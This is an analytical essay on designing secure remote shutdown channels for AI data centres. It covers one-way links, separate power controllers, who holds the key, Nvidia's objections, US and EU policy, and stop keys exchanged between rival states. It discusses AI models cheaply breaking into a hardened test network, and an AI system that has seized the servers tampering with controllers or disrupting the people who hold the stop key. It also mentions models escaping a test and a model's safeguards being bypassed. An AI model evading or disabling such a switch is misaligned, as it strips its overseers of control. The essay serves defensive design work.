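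On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working on KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. By Viasat's account, attackers entered through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that staff used to manage modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

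The attack also cut off equipment that relied on the modems. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity. A command to stop them sent over the satellite link during those weeks would not have arrived. Sabotaging a shared management network can therefore disable a remote switch even if the attackers don't know the switch exists.

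A manufacturer can do the same without breaking in. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. An inverter converts a solar panel's output into the alternating current that buildings use. The incident led to a dispute between two suppliers, Deye and Sol-Ark. Reuters could not establish how many inverters had stopped. Many of the owners may not have known that their inverters could be switched off remotely.

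In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, looked for such a switch in two electric buses. It drove them into a mountain, where rock blocked outside radio signals, and examined their connections. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Yutong could reach its bus over a mobile network to install updates and diagnose faults, and this access included the battery and power controls. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not report that Yutong had ever done so. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

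Ruter found it fairly easy to isolate the Yutong bus from outside access, because the bus's systems shared one connection. Ruter also planned to delay incoming updates so that staff could inspect them first. An AI data centre has equipment from many more suppliers, so finding every support link would take much longer.

### The cost of breaking in

Operators usually protect shared equipment by putting it on a separate, well-defended network. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence that an AI system can cheaply break into such a network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help.

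*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test network, Zero Energy, which AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. NCSC helped review the design. The network represented a company doing sensitive research, and had separate sections for office work, management and research. Administrators had a dedicated computer for sensitive tasks, and the systems signed or encrypted their internal traffic. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section.

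AISI spent five months building the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

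Several of the test's conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards.
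- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The network was also small, with no real users or old equipment. However, AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

At the test's $168 an attempt, 100 attempts would cost $16,800, while Thiergart and colleagues expect the attackers in their SL5 draft to spend up to $1 billion. The test targeted a group of Windows computers rather than power equipment, and it doesn't show what an attack on a particular data centre would cost. Still, an operator can no longer assume that only a well-funded group could get through a hardened management network.

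AI has also made it cheaper to find new flaws. Moore used several AI models to search 282 versions of controller firmware from 40 manufacturers. The work used 38 billion tokens in a month and produced 123 confirmed findings, although most leads were wrong. At the price per token in AISI's test, the tokens would cost about $87,000, or roughly $700 per finding. The comparison is rough because Moore used different models and half of the tokens went to large-scale measurement.

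An attack through a one-way link would be harder than the one AISI tested. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and combined what they had learned from different systems. They could do this only because the systems replied. An attacker using a one-way link receives no replies, so they have to prepare the attack elsewhere and send it without knowing whether it worked. They could still exploit a flaw they had already tested on an identical device, so a one-way link offers less protection if the receiver is a common commercial model.

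### Keeping the switch separate

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that an intruder in an AI cluster's management equipment can spread across the whole cluster. It recommends isolating the management network and protecting it as strictly as the operator's most sensitive systems. That is good advice for everyday administration, but a shutdown channel needs more protection because it has to work even after an intruder has got in.

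The table compares four further measures.

| Measure | Theft through the shutdown path | Sabotage | Disabled shutdown | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate power controller | Prevents it | Limits it to power cuts | Prevents it, unless the intruder reaches the controller | Updates, repairs and resets, which staff have to do on site |
| Diode in front of the management network | Prevents it on that link | Makes it harder, because the attacker gets no replies | Doesn't prevent it | Remote diagnosis, because logs and screens can't leave |
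| Permission only to power off | Helps, unless a flaw bypasses the login | Helps, unless a flaw bypasses the login | Doesn't prevent it | Restarts and repairs, which need another account |
| No manufacturers' links | Closes those routes | Closes those routes | Closes those routes | Updates and support, which arrive more slowly |

**A separate power controller** is a receiver wired to its own breakers, with no data connection to the servers. Someone who stole its credentials could cut the power, but could not open a console or replace a server's firmware. An AI system in control of every server could not send it a command. Cutting the mains supply also turns off the management controllers, including any that run malicious firmware.

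Separate equipment costs more and adds work. Staff have to update the wiring whenever they move racks, and visit the site to fix faults they could otherwise fix remotely. The power cut is also abrupt, whereas a management controller can signal the operating system to shut down in an orderly way.

**A diode in front of the management network** would be difficult to use with existing tools, because IPMI and Redfish both rely on replies, even for logging in. The operator would need a small computer on the inner side to receive stop commands and log in to the controllers on the key-holder's behalf. That computer would hold the passwords for many servers, which makes it an attractive target. An AI system that had taken over a server could still tamper with its controller, because the diode sits at the edge of the network, not between the server and the controller.

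An inward diode would hamper administrators more than the key-holder, because administrators diagnose faults by reading logs, temperatures and error messages, and the diode lets none of these out. If they keep an ordinary connection for this work, a thief can use it too.

**Power-off permissions** are the cheapest measure because they need little new hardware. The standard roles are too broad, so the operator would probably have to write its own or put a gateway in front of the controllers. The gateway could pass on only the power-off command and refuse requests to start or restart a server. Staff would then need a different account to bring servers back after a drill.

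Permissions protect only against people who go through the login. Someone using the AMI flaw could have created a new administrator account, however tightly the operator had limited the key-holder's account. A power-off permission is therefore a sensible extra precaution but a poor reason to connect an emergency channel to the controllers.

**Removing manufacturers' links** would have protected the owners of the solar inverters, and it also protects against someone who breaks into the manufacturer. But it slows maintenance, because engineers have to travel to the site and staff have to fetch, test and carry in updates. When CISA listed the AMI flaw, it set a three-week deadline, which isn't long to update thousands of servers by hand. Some manufacturers may also refuse to guarantee repair times without remote access.

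A remote-access link that is normally unplugged is a reasonable compromise for ordinary equipment. Staff plug it in for an appointment, watch what the manufacturer does and unplug it afterwards. The shutdown receiver shouldn't have even this kind of link.

Of the four measures, the separate power controller deals best with an AI system that already controls the servers, and that situation is the main reason for having an emergency switch. The operator can still use the management controllers to save work. When a stop command arrives, these controllers could start an orderly shutdown of the servers while a timer on the separate circuit runs for perhaps 30 seconds. The timer should then cut the power regardless of what the controllers report.

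## Who holds the switch, and how it can be abused

A separate power controller keeps an intruder in the servers away from the shutdown switch, but it accepts a valid command from anyone who has the key. The key-holder can halt the data centre with or without good reason, or by mistake, and so can anyone who steals the key. A one-way channel stops them from copying the model through the link, but it doesn't prevent an unjustified shutdown.

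An operator could also trigger a shutdown by mistake. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The employee could send the alert without anyone else's approval, and the correction took 38 minutes because nobody had prepared a message to cancel it. Requiring a second person's approval and using a separate key for drills would protect a shutdown channel against the same error.

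A false stop does much less damage than the theft of a model, because the operator can restart the equipment. If computing costs $2 per chip per hour, a 100,000-chip site loses $4.8 million worth of computing in a day, plus any unsaved work and whatever its customers lose. But someone who has stolen the key can send the command again after every restart. The operator would then have to disconnect the receiver, leaving the site without an emergency switch until the key was replaced.

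A recovery key could shorten that gap. The receiver would store two public keys, one for checking stop commands and one used only to check a message that replaces the first key. The key-holder would keep the private half of the recovery key offline, perhaps in a safe. Someone who stole the private key for stop commands could stop the data centre but couldn't lock out the key's rightful holder. Stealing the recovery key would make that possible, so it needs even better protection.

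### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes controls that could disable a chip remotely without its user's knowledge and consent. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. A built-in switch creates a single point of failure, because one flaw or stolen key could let an attacker disable every chip that contains it. The switch would also be permanent, since an owner can't remove a circuit from a finished chip.

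The company also points out that its chips run CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a switch in every chip would affect those too. This argument may be right even though the company has a commercial interest in making it, since foreign customers may not want hardware that someone else can turn off.

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as a historical example. The US National Security Agency developed the chip to encrypt telephone calls, and the government introduced it in 1993. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the owner's calls.

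The Clipper chip attached a record to each call that investigators needed to decrypt it, and the chip at the other end would not work without a valid record. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the validity check was only 16 bits long. A user could find a false record that passed the check by trial and error, which kept the call encrypted but prevented investigators from decrypting it. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

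The flaw Blaze found in Clipper helped the chip's owner escape government control, although NVIDIA presents Clipper as a warning about malicious parties who exploit a government's way in. Shutdown switches have the same problem as Clipper, because a data centre's owner has the easiest access to the receiver and may want to disable it.

A thief with both halves of a Clipper key could have listened in secret for years, whereas a stolen shutdown key reveals nothing about the model and can't be used secretly, because using it shuts down the data centre.

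The table compares Nvidia's objections with a one-way shutdown receiver that stands outside the chips and controls their power.

| Objection | Harm | Whether a one-way receiver answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders gain hidden access to the hardware | Theft | Yes, on that link, because data can't leave and staff can see the receiver |
| A government can read users' data, as with Clipper | Theft | Yes, on that link |
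| The switch also affects scanners and radar | Sabotage | Yes, if only AI data centres install receivers |
| A flaw in the hardware is permanent | Sabotage | Mostly, because staff can replace the receiver |
| One flaw or stolen key disables everything | Sabotage | No, although separate keys limit the damage |
| Someone else can stop equipment the owner has paid for | Loss of trust | No, because the switch exists to do this |
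| Foreign customers stop trusting American technology | Loss of trust | No, unless they trust the key-holder |

The most serious remaining objection is that the channel creates a single point of failure. One satellite broadcast could carry stop commands to a hundred data centres. Signing them all with one key would be convenient, but anyone who stole that key could shut down all hundred. Giving each site its own key helps only if the key-holder stores the keys in different places, because a thief could otherwise take them all at once. A flaw in a widely used receiver model would also affect every site that used it, which is a reason to buy receivers from more than one manufacturer.

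Nvidia prefers optional software that the customer controls, and it argues that good security comes from several layers of protection. Its post is about the misuse of chips and doesn't cover an AI system that its operator has lost control of. A separate shutdown circuit would add a layer of protection against that danger. Software under the customer's control would offer only weak protection, because the AI system might have taken it over.

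### China and the H20

Nvidia published its post during a dispute with the Chinese government over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to meet American export limits. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to have tracking functions, and statements by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoors.

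A chip has to send data to report its location, so a buyer could defeat tracking by blocking outgoing traffic. That wouldn't disable a hidden off-switch, which only has to receive a signal. The one-way hardware that protects a model against theft, which blocks outgoing data, would therefore still let a shutdown signal reach the chips if the receiver passed it on.

A sealed network would keep the signal out, unless staff carried in a software update that contained it. A hidden licence timer would work even there, because it stops the chip without a signal. But the timer would be hard to keep secret, since chips would fail wherever nobody renewed their licences.

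Buyers have no practical way to prove that a chip lacks a hidden switch. A chip has far too many transistors to check one by one, and taking it apart destroys it. An optical receiver is much easier to check, because an inspector can see that it has no light source and follow the wire to the breakers. A government that wants other countries to accept a shutdown switch would therefore do better to propose a visible receiver than a circuit inside the chip. The receiver still couldn't settle China's question, because the chips could also contain an undeclared switch.

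### Choosing a key-holder

Nobody meets all three requirements for a key-holder, who needs to know when something has gone wrong, be willing to act and have little to gain from a false stop.

| Key-holder | Advantage | Weakness | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Knows the building and who uses it | Loses money by stopping, and may be under attack itself | Stopping a customer over a commercial dispute |
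| AI developer | Knows the model best | Loses money by stopping, and often doesn't own the building | Stopping a competitor in a shared building |
| Chipmaker | Has customers in many countries | A single theft could affect all of them | Forcing customers to accept new terms |
| Government | Can act when companies refuse | Depends on others for technical knowledge | Putting pressure on critics or foreign countries |
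| Several parties jointly | No member can stop the site alone | Needs time to agree | Collusion |
| Rival state | Watches closely for danger | Gains from the other side's losses | Stopping sites for military or economic advantage |

The operator can already switch off its own building, so giving it the only remote key would add little. A developer is a better choice for its own models, as OpenAI showed when it deactivated its research model in July 2026. But the developer is less suitable when another company has adapted the model and runs it on rented machines, as in Colgan and colleagues' example of the hacking system. A stop key would have given the original developer some control over that system, but only if the firm renting the machines had agreed.

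Private companies can misuse a switch without a government order. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, gives the example of SpaceX, which decided for itself how far Ukraine could use its Starlink satellite service. A chipmaker with a shutdown key for every data centre would have similar discretion over far more customers.

Having a group hold the switch is the best general protection against abuse, provided that no single authority can pressure enough members to force or block a stop. Suppose any three of five key-holders can order a stop. If three of them work in the United States, the US government could force a stop by ordering those three to sign. It could also block a stop by forbidding them to sign, because only two key-holders would be left. With at most two key-holders in any one country, no government could do either alone.

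Groups take longer to act than individuals. A designer could reduce this delay by linking the number of signatures to the length of the stop. Any one of the five could stop the data centre for an hour, while the others looked at the evidence. If three agreed, they would send a second command that kept the site off until someone reset it. A mistaken or malicious member could then cause only an hour's outage at a time, although the group would have to replace a member who kept doing it.

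If the group can't meet before the hour ends, perhaps because the AI system has disrupted its communications, the operator may restart a dangerous system. The first command should therefore last long enough for the group to meet under bad conditions, which may mean a day instead of an hour.

### Stopping a service by legal order

A government can stop an AI service without special hardware if the company running it complies. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Chavez, this was the first time the government had used export controls to take a working AI model off the market. Someone had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards, and officials feared serious cyberattacks. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable.

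The order applied to every foreign national, including those at allied institutions, and Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone. The government later reversed the order.

The order worked because Anthropic was willing to carry it out and still controlled its own systems. It concerned access to the models, so it didn't require the company to turn off any chips. A hardware switch would matter if the company refused, couldn't be reached or had lost control of the software it would use to comply.

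The episode also shows how a shutdown can affect far more users than its purpose requires. The government was worried about foreign users, but American customers lost the models too. A power switch is even less selective, because it can shut off particular racks but not particular users.

### European fears of foreign control

In the same month, the European Commission presented a package of laws to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

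Chavez argues that Virkkunen combined two separate powers of the US government. The "kill switch" is the power to disable a system by cutting off the services or updates it needs, mainly through sanctions and export controls. The "long arm" is the power to make an American company hand over data it holds abroad.

A one-way shutdown channel physically separates the power to halt a data centre from the power to read its data. A US agency that held the stop key to a data centre in Europe could halt it but could not use the link to read anything inside. Europeans would still worry about both powers, though. If an American company ran the data centre, US law could compel it to supply the data through its ordinary connections. The agency could also still halt the site, which is the power Virkkunen named.

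A case at the International Criminal Court shows what they fear. After the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, he reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court itself had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected that testimony, after reports that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the whole service.

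The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels of protection from foreign interference, and government agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Chavez doubts that European ownership would achieve this, because a European company may still run on American chips, software and updates. The same objection applies to a switch inside an American chip, whoever owns the data centre. A separate receiver avoids this problem because it can store a European authority's public key, and the chip's maker then has no part in the shutdown.

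Chavez would rather have the United States limit its own use of the power. It would cut off an ally only on specific grounds, such as theft of model weights or diversion of technology to banned users. Except in an emergency, it would give notice first. It would also choose the narrowest measure that worked and leave essential public services such as health care running.

A shutdown receiver can enforce some of these limits. For instance, the operator can keep a hospital's racks off the receiver's circuit. But no circuit can check whether the key-holder had proper grounds or gave notice. Those limits depend on law, and Chavez warns that a president can reverse a promise overnight if it rests only on an executive order.

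The United States has made a firmer kind of promise about its satellite navigation system, GPS. It used to degrade the civilian signal deliberately. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building its future satellites without the ability to do so. Foreign users can rely more on missing hardware than on a policy, just as an operator can rely more on a missing light source than on a firewall rule. But a country that gives up the ability to stop AI data centres can't stop them in an emergency either.

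### What American proposals would require

Congress had passed no kill-switch law by late November 2026. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July, but it was still in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, newly elected to the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, wanted the bill passed before the end of the session.

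Lieu had a draft before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. The version on his website, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), carries the date 13 July. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through CISA. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and milder steps such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential work to an earlier version.

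After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take any of the four actions, but the company would still hold the switch. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines. The maximum fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, the lowest revenue the draft covers. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day than it paid in fines. The attorney general could also take a company to court, but a case may be too slow in an emergency.

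A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights, so it couldn't use a shutdown that destroyed the only decryption key. It would also have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would check this by an audit, remote measurements, a visit or other examination. None of these duties requires a two-way shutdown link, because the company could confirm by telephone and inspectors could look at the breakers.

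The U.S. Congress draft does not require companies to secure the channel itself. A switch could meet the draft's requirements even if it accepted unsigned commands, ran on the same servers as the model or gave a thief a way to copy the weights. The draft does count interference with a shutdown and a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as serious incidents, but those clauses apply only after something has failed. A security requirement would fit naturally in the voluntary shutdown standards that CISA would have to publish within 180 days.

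The draft also leaves out some important cases. It covers only companies that meet the revenue threshold and offer others systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing. The mid-sized hacking firm that Colgan and colleagues imagined would probably earn too little to be covered.

A serious incident must also occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the models escaped. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company in OpenAI's position would have a good argument that the government couldn't give it an order.

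On 16 September 2026, the Republican senator John Kennedy tried and failed to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. The developer, not the government, would decide when to use it.

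Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. Paul's question is about which systems a law should cover, and a rule that applied to large data centres instead of "advanced" models would largely avoid the problem.

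Feldgoise and colleagues list three other recent moves to require kill switches: Senate bill 5417, a House bill from Thomas Kean, and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September 2026. They note that some current proposals would let government officials order a shutdown. Lieu's bill and Kennedy's differ mainly on this point.

Lieu's approach would do little to calm European fears. It would let the department stop a system, demand documents, inspect sites and, where the law allows, investigate abroad, which combines what Chavez calls the kill switch and the long arm. A law could instead require a switch that works without giving the government any access to the data centre's contents, and one-way hardware would let a foreign customer check that no data could leave through the link.

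### Giving a rival state the key

Rival states have the strongest reasons to want each other's AI systems stopped. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argue that a state might sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival was about to gain a decisive lead. It could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. They argue that neither side would risk a bid for dominance because each would know this. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

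An intruder who can sabotage a training run by cyberattack may also be able to copy the model. The victim can't easily tell which the intruder intends, so states have to treat every intrusion as possible theft. If two states instead gave each other a stop key for their largest data centres, over links that carry signals only inward, either could halt the other's systems without being able to copy its models. This arrangement is an inference from how one-way links work, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't propose it.

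| | Threat of sabotage | Exchanged one-way stop keys |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | None | Both states agree beforehand |
| Access to the model | Likely, in a cyberattack | None through the link |
| Who did it | Often unclear | The command carries a signature |
| Damage | Hard to limit, and possibly deadly | Lost computing time, if essential services are on separate circuits |
| Secret data centres | Within reach if spies find them | Out of reach |
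| What the target can do | Improve its defences | Disconnect the receiver, and break the agreement |

The arrangement would be easy to abuse. A state that was falling behind could keep its rival's data centres switched off to catch up. The rival could do the same in return, but the state with less computing power might be happy to see both sides stop.

A hash chain could limit the number of stops. Each state would receive a chain of, say, ten values for each of the other's declared sites, and each value would halt that site for 24 hours. Once a state had used all ten, it could not halt the site again until both sides installed a new chain. The worst abuse would halt a site for ten days a year, or 2.7% of its computing time, which a government might accept in return for less fear of an attack. Ten days may be too short to resolve a real emergency, but it would give the two governments time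 to talk.

Rationing stops doesn't help much if a state can use them all at once. At the start of a war, it could halt every declared site on the other side for ten days in a row. No government would connect military systems to such a switch, and some might not connect civilian systems that their economies depend on. The exchange therefore makes most sense for sites that train new models, where a pause of a few days does little immediate harm.

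The host would also control the building, so it could cut the cable to the receiver and move the work elsewhere. The other state would need seals, inspectors or a status signal to know that its key still worked, but these would only confirm that the declared sites were connected. A state that wanted to cheat would build an undeclared data centre, and the other state would still have to rely on the threat of sabotage to counter it.

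A stolen key would be most dangerous where two states can shut down each other's data centres. The signature on a command proves which key signed it, but not who used the key. If a third country or a criminal group stole one state's key and halted the other's data centres during a crisis, the victim would have what looked like proof of a hostile act by the first state. A 24-hour limit on each shutdown would at least let both governments investigate before the victim had lost much.
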